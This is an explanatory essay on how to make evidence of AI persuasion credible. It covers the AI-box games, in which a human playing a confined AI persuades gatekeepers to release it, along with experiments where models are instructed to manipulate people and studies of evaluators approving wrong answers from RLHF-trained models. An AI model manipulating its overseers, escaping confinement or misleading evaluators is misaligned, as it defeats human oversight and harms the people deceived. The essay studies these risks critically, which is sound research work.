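# Making evidence of AI persuasion and manipulation credible when transcripts may be hazardous

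## What is the difficulty with evidence whose transcripts stay secret?

The AI-box experiments are private text conversations in which one person plays an AI confined to a computer and another plays the gatekeeper, the only person who can let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher, began them in March 2002 and played the AI in the five best-known sessions. Three of the gatekeepers let him out. The players have disclosed almost nothing beyond who won, so people have argued for more than twenty years about results they cannot inspect.

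Researchers now face the same difficulty outside the game. Universities and AI companies run persuasion experiments with real AI models in place of a human actor, partly to learn whether an AI could talk its way past an overseer, a person whose job is to judge, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Persuasion is influence, whether honest or dishonest, aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. The obvious evidence for either is the transcript, the full text of a conversation between a participant and an AI. Outsiders who cannot read it have trouble telling whether the overseer met a good argument, met a dishonest one, or simply got tired. But making the transcript available to them would also make it available to anyone who wants to learn how to manipulate people. Some transcripts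 are therefore an information hazard, a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information.

### The game and its record

The game grew out of a recurring argument, which *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents as a short dialogue on a mailing list. One speaker proposes keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that an AI much smarter than a human would talk them into releasing it. The first speaker cannot imagine what it could say to persuade them, because a person can always say no. The second then offers a bet in which they talk for two hours in a private chat channel, and the gatekeeper gets $10 if the AI is still in the box at the end.

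Nathan Russell took that bet in March 2002 and David McFadzean took it in July, for $20. Both let the AI out. The two sides had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky published the full rules after the second session, as a guide for anyone who wanted to run another. Under these rules, the AI player may lie and may promise anything inside the fiction, but may not offer or threaten anything real. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing to give reasons. A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words by accident would not win. The gatekeeper also settles any dispute over the rules. Yudkowsky reports that he followed the AI player's rules in both early sessions, and regrets not specifying the gatekeeper's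 rules before them.

Yudkowsky played three more sessions that he never added to the page of rules. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how people offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into a release. In 2002 the AI player had paid for failing, whereas these gatekeepers would pay for giving in, and Yudkowsky first checked that they could afford it. He won the first of the three sessions, lost the next two and stopped. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he wrote.

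### Reasons for the secrecy

Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's main reason is that people who read how a gatekeeper gave in would say that they would have held out, and would go on believing themselves immune. It is harder for them to convince themselves of this if they don't know what happened. The rule also spares both players embarrassment, so neither has to hold back. In a reply to the mailing list on 9 July 2002, headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". (On many computers, the root password gives complete control of the machine.) The line is at least half a joke, but it is also an early example of citing information hazard as a reason to keep a persuasion transcript secret.

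Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, reported a later game against a housemate who goes by Ra. In the discussion underneath, one of the two players defended the secrecy rule, saying the conversation would have gone differently if they had expected to publish it. This is a problem for any study of persuasion, because people guard what they say when they know strangers will read it, and a gatekeeper with an audience has a reputation to protect.

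Embarrassment, hazard and the effect of being watched are drawbacks of publishing that a researcher might accept or reduce. The wish to stop readers from saying "I wouldn't have been convinced" is a different kind of reason for secrecy, because that reaction is sometimes correct. A reader who says it may be fooling himself, but the gatekeeper may also have given in for a reason that would move few other people, in which case the reader has found a real limit of the result. One commenter on Datawitch's post made this point, and it is hard to see how to answer it without somebody reading the transcript.

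### What three wins in five can show

Three wins in five is 60%, but five sessions pin down very little. Suppose that the AI player has the same chance *p* of winning every session and that no session affects another. The standard exact calculation of a 95% interval looks for the values of *p* at which the actual record would start to be surprising. The lower end is the value at which three or more wins in five would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

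$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.025$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.147. At the upper end, where three or fewer wins would be equally rare, *p* ≈ 0.947. So the record is consistent with a player who wins anywhere from about one session in seven to almost nineteen in twenty.

Even this overstates what the sessions show, because the calculation treats all five as samples from the same population, which they were not. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated confinement as a safety strategy and who said they could not imagine an AI persuading them. The later gatekeepers, by his own account, were mostly curious. All five had volunteered, and he chose whom to accept and when to quit. The pattern of wins is weak evidence that people resist better when thousands of dollars are at stake, or for any other explanation. He won both games with small stakes and only one of the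 three with large ones, but if three wins had fallen at random among the five sessions, both small-stakes games would have been wins three times in ten.

The public may also hear about only some of the games. Until the 2008 essay, an outsider who followed the published page knew of two sessions and two wins, a record that fits any true rate from 16% to 100%. One commenter under the essay, who had been about to offer a bet, said he had only known of the successes. Nothing suggests that Yudkowsky meant to mislead anyone, and he disclosed the losses himself, but the estimate fell from 100% to 60% when he mentioned three more games. Commenters on Datawitch's post raised the same worry about the game in general, since a gatekeeper who wins easily, as everyone expected, has no story to tell. At least two of them had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered how many such wins go unreported. Nobody knows,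 so nobody can calculate a success rate for the game as a whole.

### The case against, and the case for

The bluntest objection is that the players made it up. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky quotes a forum user who thought either the tests were fake or Yudkowsky had "creepy mind-control powers". Michael Wiik, an early sceptic on the mailing list, asked what would stop the person playing the AI from lying, including when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied on 7 July 2002, in another message headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that the gatekeeper judges any breach of the rules and must be the one to announce a release. He argued that the AI player therefore cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting this consent "shows something in itself".

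That answer addresses a dishonest AI player but not collusion. Agreeing to report a release that never took place is a much smaller thing than letting out a dangerous AI. A gatekeeper might even do it from good motives, believing that the public should take the risk more seriously. The two losses are some evidence against collusion, since a player who was arranging results had no obvious reason to arrange defeats and forgo the money. They are weaker evidence about the 2002 sessions, which had different gatekeepers and trivial stakes.

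Other critics accept that the gatekeepers told the truth but worry about the design. A careful reader of the transcript might notice a flaw that both participants missed. Questioning the participants does not solve this problem, because a sceptic would have to think of each possible flaw before asking about it. Some readers also suspect that the sessions relied on a trick that would no longer seem impressive once explained. Yudkowsky denies using any clever trick and says that he "just did it the hard way", but readers cannot check this without the transcripts.

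Defenders reply that critics mistake the experiment's purpose, which was to test the strong claim that text cannot persuade a person who has firmly resolved to keep an AI confined to release it. One counterexample refutes that claim, whatever the success rate. The rate matters little for security either, since an AI with a 1% chance of success in each conversation would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A human also played the AI in the game, and if a human can sometimes succeed in two hours, a far more capable AI with more time should find it easier.

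This argument is logically sound, and it answers complaints about the small sample. But one example can refute a claim only if the example is genuine, and readers can't check that while the transcripts stay secret. The experiment also differed from a real case. The gatekeepers knew that there was no AI in the box, and in 2002 a wrong decision cost them $10 or $20. When a commenter raised this, Datawitch conceded that the stakes were lower than in reality but pointed out that the task was easier too, since a gatekeeper has to last two hours against another human, while a real overseer might face a superhuman AI every working day. Datawitch did not think that the two differences cancel exactly, and called the result weak evidence. Yudkowsky's own page of rules likewise describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

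### Three separate things to trust

Much of this disagreement comes from conflating three things a reader must believe before relying on such a result: that the event happened, that the researchers measured it correctly, and that it generalises to other people and settings. These beliefs differ in how much secrecy weakens them and how much publishing the transcripts would restore them.

In the AI box experiment, the evidence for what happened in each session is the word of the two people who took part. Yudkowsky recommended that players announce the game and its stake on a public forum in advance, and that the gatekeeper report any release in a digitally signed message. The announcement makes it harder to hide a game that went badly. The signature proves who sent the message, but not that the message is true. Publishing the transcript would help somewhat, because two hours of believable dialogue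 take more effort to invent than a one-line email, but two people willing to fake a result could also fake a conversation.

Withholding the transcripts does the most harm to correct measurement. Each session yields one result, whether the AI was released, and it comes from the gatekeeper, who is the person being tested. To count a release as persuasion, readers have to know that the gatekeeper was determined at the start and gave in because of what the AI player wrote. Some of this can be checked without publishing the transcript. In July 2002 Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the mailing list, proposed a public conversation with the gatekeeper beforehand, in which third parties would ask why the AI should stay in the box and offer further reasons to keep it there. Readers could then see how firm the gatekeeper was, and a change of mind would impress them more. Yudkowsky called this "a very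 interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time. A commenter on Datawitch's post proposed a check for after the game, in which a trusted third party would read the log with both players' permission and tell the public only whether certain suspicions, such as a real bribe, are true.

A single transcript, even a complete one, cannot show whether a result generalises. That takes more sessions with more people. Scientists distinguish reproduction, which means getting the reported numbers again from the same data, from replication, which means running the study again with new participants and new data. Reproducing the AI-box result is trivial, because the data consist of five outcomes and anyone can count the wins. Replicating it is harder. The game between Datawitch and Ra was a loose replication, with new players and the same result, but they played without a stake, did not register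 the game in advance and ran well past the two hours. They also lived together, so the AI player knew the gatekeeper far better than a stranger would. And because Yudkowsky has never explained his method, Ra could not know whether it was using the same one.

The game is even further from the situation of a working overseer. Its rules let one gatekeeper decide alone and forbid consulting real friends, whereas an organisation could require several people to agree before anything left the box. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers among the variants worth trying, but left it to others to try.

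## What have studies of AI persuasion found, and what did they let others see?

The public learned the outcomes of the five best-known AI-box sessions but never saw the conversations. Researchers at universities, at AI companies and in the British government have since run randomized persuasion experiments with comparison groups and thousands of participants each. Their main finding is that a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot can shift political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. Outsiders can check this without reading any conversation, because the shift is calculated from answers that participants gave before and after. Explanations of how the AI persuaded people, and claims that it manipulated them, are harder to check because they depend on somebody's reading of the transcripts.

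### How far opinions move

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran what they believe is the largest investigation so far, in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that argued for an assigned side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In all, 19 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) argued about 707 issues. The persuasive effect is the difference between two averages of the final ratings:

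$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuasive chat}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

The control group had no persuasive conversation. Comparing the other participants with this group separates the effect of persuasion from the ordinary change in people's answers when they rate the same statement twice. Results are in percentage points (pp), and one pp is one point on the 0–100 scale of agreement.

On average, the persuasive conversations moved people by 9.4 percentage points. The combination of model, instructions and training that the researchers predicted would persuade best moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved people by about 3 points more. Adapting the arguments to the individual, which many commentators had feared most, added only about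 0.4 points.

The published abstract reports 76,977 participants, but according to the supplement, this is the sum of the three experiments' samples, which included 42,357 different people, counted by Prolific account. The average person therefore took part almost twice. Random assignment still protects the comparison within each experiment, but a returning participant adds less information about the public than a new one would, and may have worked out what the researchers are testing.

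*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in real elections. The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election. They also ran a similar experiment before the 2025 Polish presidential election and a smaller one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. In the national elections, each participant talked with an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates. The researchers then compared people whose AI favoured one candidate with people whose AI favoured the other, so the difference combines the effects of persuasion in both directions.

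In the United States, people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 pp more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump AI. The gap for Donald Trump was 2.2 pp. The corresponding gaps were 8 to 10 pp in Canada and 6 to 9 pp in Poland. The American vote-choice analysis was exploratory, but the outcomes the researchers had named in advance also moved, with preference between the candidates shifting by about three points on a 0–100 scale. In the journal's peer review file, Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts changed little. That is plausible, but one referee pointed out that the countries also differ in their party systems and in how polarised their voters are.

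### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first experiment after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues reached 1,936 of their American participants after 41 days on average and estimated that about a third of the change in individuals' preferences remained. Someone whose preference had moved by ten points during the study was, on average, still a little over three points from where they had started.

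The longest follow-up comes from newer experiments by an overlapping team. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 2,782 people for their opinions again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, about 14% of its original size. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, 40% remaining after one month would mean about 0.01% remaining after ten. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the fading happens early and that a small part of the effect lasts.

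The persistence of the effects also helps address a common worry about such experiments, that participants work out what the researchers want and oblige them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that such compliance is hard to reconcile with effects that last for months. A participant could repeat an earlier answer for consistency, but after ten months few people would remember what number they had given.

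### AI against human persuaders

Most of the 2026 paper concerns whether AI persuades better than skilled human persuaders. Four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, compared AI models with several groups of humans. Ordinary people recruited through Prolific shifted opinions by 4.7 pp compared with a neutral chat. The 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants shifted them by 7.2 pp. The strongest group at the first attempt, at 8.3 pp, was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 pp. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters.

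The researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 pp. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 pp, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage in typed conversation is real, but much of it may come from the typed format, and it is weak evidence about meetings where both sides have to speak.

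In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Those who had talked with the AI gave almost 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new chance to donate and found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Older evidence looks rather different. In December 2025 Hölbling and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of existing studies, that covered seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders and found no overall difference. The two results are compatible, because an average near zero can combine older models that were less persuasive than humans with newer ones that were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) themselves accept that early systems were no more persuasive than humans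 on average. The average could also mislead if journals and authors tend to leave some results unpublished, since the meta-analysis could then combine only the rest. Hölbling and colleagues looked for this publication bias and found mixed signs.

The usual checks start from a simple expectation. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely, and large studies should cluster near the true value. If nobody has suppressed anything, the scatter should be about even on both sides. If small studies with disappointing results stayed in a drawer, one side will look thin. Egger's test turns this into a regression. For each estimate $y_i$ with standard error $s_i$, it fits

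$$\frac{y_i}{s_i} = a + b\,\frac{1}{s_i} + \varepsilon_i$$

The slope $b$ estimates the underlying effect. The intercept $a$ should be zero if small and large studies find similar effects, and it moves away from zero if the small studies' results are skewed in one direction. Trim-and-fill tests the scatter for lopsidedness and also tries to correct it. It estimates how many studies are missing on the thin side, temporarily removes that many of the most extreme results from the other side, recalculates the centre, and repeats until the estimated number of missing studies stops changing. It then restores the removed studies, adds an invented mirror image of each on the thin side, and recalculates the average. The two methods can give different results on the same data because they measure lopsidedness differently.

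Hölbling and colleagues had 12 estimates, too few for either method to settle much. Egger's test fits two quantities, which leaves ten degrees of freedom, so the intercept must be at least 2.23 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true intercept would have to be about 3.1 standard errors from zero, so the test would miss all but severe bias. The 12 estimates also came from only seven studies, so one odd study can put several points on the same side.

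More data would not remove every ambiguity. Small studies may differ from large ones for innocent reasons, such as using an older model or choosing issues on which people change their minds easily. These methods are also poorly suited to detecting bias against unexciting results. "AI beats humans" and "humans still beat AI" are both better headlines than "they came out about the same". If results of that last kind were the ones missing, the scatter would have a gap in the middle but could still be symmetrical.

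### Findings that depend on reading the conversations

Researchers did not have to judge what the AI had written to produce the figures so far, but they usually do to explain them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 pp, against 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Several approaches borrowed from psychology, including reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

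To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify every checkable factual claim in the AI's messages, and it found 466,769. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, about 0.3 pp for each extra claim. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. The researchers also randomized only the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may change a conversation's tone and structure as well as its number of claims.

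When the AI in the 2026 paper was slowed down, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and its advantage disappeared, which gives some support to the same explanation. But slowing it down also shortened everything else it wrote, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) say their data cannot show why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a given person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

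Many of the claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. The share tended to be lower where the AI was most persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims made the AI more persuasive by telling a large model, Llama 3.1, to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims but did not persuade people any better. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of making a great many claims than the reason the AI persuaded people. People also seem poor at noticing them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt that the persuader had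 lied (a correlation of 0.05). In January 2026, Costello and colleagues reported three experiments, with 2,724 participants, on persuading people into conspiracy beliefs. An earlier experiment had used a chatbot known as DebunkBot to try to talk people out of them.

Two professional fact-checkers tested the AI rater's accuracy scores on 198 of the 668,823 AI messages in the 2025 experiments. Their counts of claims correlated with the AI rater's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. These correlations are high, but they show only that the fact-checkers and the AI rater put the claims in a similar order. If the AI rater had scored every claim ten points too high, the correlation would be the same and the 81% would be too high. All 198 messages also came from conversations with a single version of GPT-4o, so the test cannot show whether the AI rater scored the other 18 models' claims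 by the same standard. Someone with the transcripts could settle both doubts by checking a new sample. The public data are enough to rerun the analysis of the scores, but not to check the scores themselves.

The election study shows that labels drawn from transcripts can mislead researchers. Lin and colleagues had two language models score each conversation for 27 persuasion strategies. In the American data, conversations in which the AI responded more closely to the person's own arguments were also more persuasive, which made personalisation look important. But when the researchers told some of the models in Poland not to personalise, persuasion did not fall significantly. A similar test gave more support to the idea that using facts makes an AI more persuasive. In Canada, talking with an AI that favoured the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who intended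 to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when the AI could use facts, and by 2.5 points when the researchers told it not to.

### Counting manipulation

These experiments measured persuasion of any kind, while *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) aimed to measure manipulation in particular. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards instead. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the others, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

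An LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores text, then searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not. The second figure is more worrying, but it does not show how often such cues appear in everyday use, because the model was still following instructions to pursue a hidden goal.

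The extra manipulation often made no detectable difference. On public policy, the only subject where the researchers counted cues, the openly manipulative version of the AI used more than three times as many as the other version. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the openly manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already held, but not significantly better at reversing them or at getting people to invest part of their bonus. On supplements, it reversed more views than either the other version or the cards. Where the experiments found no significant difference, one version may still have been more persuasive than the other.

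Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual cues with outcomes, and revised these results after correcting a data-filtering error. Some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less. Perhaps some cues backfire, or perhaps the model used them when a person was already resisting, in which case the cue would be associated with failure without causing it. The order of events within each conversation would help to distinguish these explanations, but a table of correlations doesn't preserve it.

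The headline numbers from these studies also aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different comparison groups. The cards were one-sided, like the AI, so the researchers were comparing the AI with another persuasive source. The supplement cards were unusually effective, which could partly explain why the AI did worst on health. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI persuasion with no persuasion, and Lin and colleagues compared two AIs arguing for opposite sides.

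### What the researchers shared

The table compares three of these projects. Preregistration means that researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before they see the data.

| Study | Preregistered | Code | Aggregate data | Prompts | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Yes, all three experiments | Public | Public | In the supplement | Raw logs withheld for privacy |
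| Lin and colleagues | Yes, with later analyses labelled as such | Analysis code posted | Numerical data posted | In the supplement | Sample AI messages in the supplement |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No mention in the main text | Testing platform public | Tables of results in the appendices | Study materials released | Stated aim to release data |

The newer experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) were all preregistered too, and the researchers put example conversations in their supplement and online repository.

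Two of the journal's referees for the election study, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, ran its public code and reported in the peer review file that the scripts reproduced the main results. They also said that some of the methods were too advanced for them to evaluate fully, and asked for a specialist to review them. Another referee had trouble downloading some of the files. Few published studies are reproduced even to this extent, but the reproduction started from a data file that already contained the labels assigned by language models, so it did not check those labels.

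A third referee asked for more, including the code that ran the AI, redacted prompts and anonymised data. Lin and colleagues replied that they had discussed the request with the editor, and that concern about misuse had shaped what they were posting. They called the work "dual use research of concern", a term for research that others could readily turn to harm. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues instead cited participants' privacy as their reason for withholding logs. Removing names and personal details can reduce a privacy problem, but someone might still learn to manipulate people from an anonymous transcript. Both teams published their prompts, so anyone can read the instructions the AI received, though not the conversations that followed.

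Publishing examples is a modest compromise, but it can resolve some doubts. One referee of the election study could not picture what an AI would write if told to praise a candidate's qualifications without using specific facts, and asked to see some real output. This was a fair request, because if the instruction had produced gibberish, the weaker effect in that condition would have shown only that gibberish is unpersuasive. The published supplement includes messages from that condition, and they are fluent, vague and encouraging, much like an ordinary campaign leaflet. A few messages were enough to answer the referee's doubt, but they could not show how often something happened, because the researchers chose which ones to print.

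Google DeepMind was testing its own model, which gives outsiders an extra reason to want the data. Akbulut and colleagues wrote that they "aim to publicly release our data". King (2026) announced on 26 March 2026, in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that the company was releasing all the materials needed to run such studies, but did not mention the participants' data. Another team could use those materials for a replication, but would need the original replies to check whether 30.3% of them contained a manipulative cue.

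## What must a study measure to show that an AI persuaded an overseer?

The study must measure whether overseers approve more wrong proposals when an AI argues for them. A proposal is anything an overseer can let through or stop, such as a program, a payment or a diagnosis. The political experiments instead measured how far paid volunteers' opinions moved, mostly on questions with no agreed right answer. When an overseer lets faulty code go live, somebody else can check that it was a mistake.

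### Why crowdworkers are weak evidence about overseers

Most of the differences between overseers and crowdworkers could make overseers either easier or harder to persuade, so we can't assume that results from crowdworkers set an upper limit on how persuadable overseers are.

Training is the protection most likely to work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. All the radiologists did well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience reduced the loss substantially, from 60 percentage points to 37, but that is still a large loss for experts doing their own job.

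Overseers who expect deception should approve fewer wrong proposals, and probably fewer right ones too. But many overseers work with a system that is nearly always right, so they have good reason to trust it this time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) told evaluators that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of its two studies, evaluators could research the model's answers online before judging them, and they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Access to records therefore helps only if people use them to look for errors, and not just for confirmation.

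Judges who confer can correct each other's mistakes or spread them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged scientific claims before and after reading a debate between two AIs. Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, an only slightly larger gain. Carro and colleagues also had judges deliberate in panels. When the judges on a panel were similar, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In diverse panels the pattern reversed.

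Overseers who make repeated decisions can learn how reliable an AI is, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on psychology undergraduates, who discussed five reasoning questions in turn with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Among students who were told the correct answer after each question, the AI persuaded 21% if it had been wrong on all four earlier questions and 67% if it had been right on all four. Among students who weren't told, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many real approvals resemble the version without feedback, because a subtle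 flaw may take months to surface.

Real consequences should make people more careful, but being careful takes time, and refusing also has downsides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as an AI's. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a right judgement for a wrong AI suggestion about as often with time pressure as without it, but their final estimates were less accurate when they were rushed.

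Nobody can use these influences to calculate an overseer result from a crowdworker result. Results do not even transfer reliably between groups of crowdworkers. When Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in Britain and the United States, 22 of 24 comparisons differed significantly. A study of overseers needs real overseers, or at least people with similar skills doing a similar job.

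### Counting wrong approvals

Counting an overseer's approvals, or how often she agrees with the AI, doesn't show whether the AI helped or misled her. Suppose she reviews ten right proposals and ten wrong ones. Working alone, she approves eight of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. After the AI argues for all twenty, she approves thirteen. If she approves all ten right proposals and three wrong ones, the AI has mostly helped her. If she approves the same eight right ones and five wrong ones, it has only misled her.

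The useful outcome is therefore the change in the wrong-approval rate:

$$W = \frac{\text{wrong proposals approved}}{\text{wrong proposals reviewed}}, \qquad \text{effect} = W_{\text{persuasive AI}} - W_{\text{comparison}}$$

In the example, *W* rises from 20% to 30% in the first case and to 50% in the second. Researchers should report the corresponding rate for right proposals alongside *W* to distinguish an AI that makes people approve more of everything from one that makes them worse at spotting errors.

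Overall accuracy can completely hide how often an AI leads people to give up right answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, see an AI's answer with its sources, and answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, as physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. If someone built an AI to be wrong on purpose, that 35% would be a better guide to the danger than the rise in accuracy.

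The choice of denominator matters just as much. The 23 lost answers are only 3% of all 736 decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a rate of about 7%, or 38 abandoned right judgements in 560 assessments. Those 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so bad advice could not have overturned a right judgement. The 7% is therefore not comparable with the 35%, and the difference is not evidence that pathology experts resist bad advice better than dermatologists do.

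All this requires researchers to know which proposals are wrong, so they usually have to plant the errors themselves. Where no right answer exists, they need some other standard. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared how people's opinions changed after conversations with AI and after deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue at length with balanced material and competing experts. The two sets of changes were positively correlated across 65 policy proposals. This is some reassurance about the AIs' influence on policy opinions, but an overseer's decision can usually be checked against a right answer, which is a better test.

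A rise in wrong approvals shows that the AI misled people, but not that it manipulated them, because a model that makes an ordinary mistake and explains it fluently will also win wrong approvals. Asking the overseers afterwards is unlikely to settle which happened. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had dealt with a consistently wrong AI rated on a seven-point scale whether it had made errors (average 5.7) and whether someone had instructed it to mislead them (average 5.9). The students knew something was wrong but could not tell which explanation was right.

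### Evidence that evaluators approve convincing mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence about people whose job is to evaluate an AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by rewarding answers that people would rate highly. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and ten students, who had ten minutes to check each computer program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

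The researchers counted wrong approvals only on items that both versions of the model failed. On the reading task, wrong approvals rose after training from 41.0% to 65.1% with one way of scoring answers during training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming, they rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The training barely improved the models' accuracy.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later tried to build on this work and noticed that the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. In the released code, they found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The part of the system that scored the answers never received the passage. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer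 correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When they restored the text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in one of the two reading set-ups.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so their criticism does not undermine the result most relevant here, that paid and experienced evaluators approved many more wrong answers from one model than from another. It does cast serious doubt on the claim that ordinary training produces such a model. The episode is also a good argument for openness, since the first clue was in the model's answers and the explanation was in the code.

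Later experiments have mostly assigned the AI a side instead of training it to win approval. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from a single AI adviser. Their average accuracy hardly changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. But it fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who started with mainstream scientific views, so the sceptics must have improved. Carro and colleagues also found almost no average change with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Neither average shows that the adviser had no influence, because an adviser that argues sometimes for true claims and sometimes for false ones can improve some judgments and worsen others by nearly the same amount.

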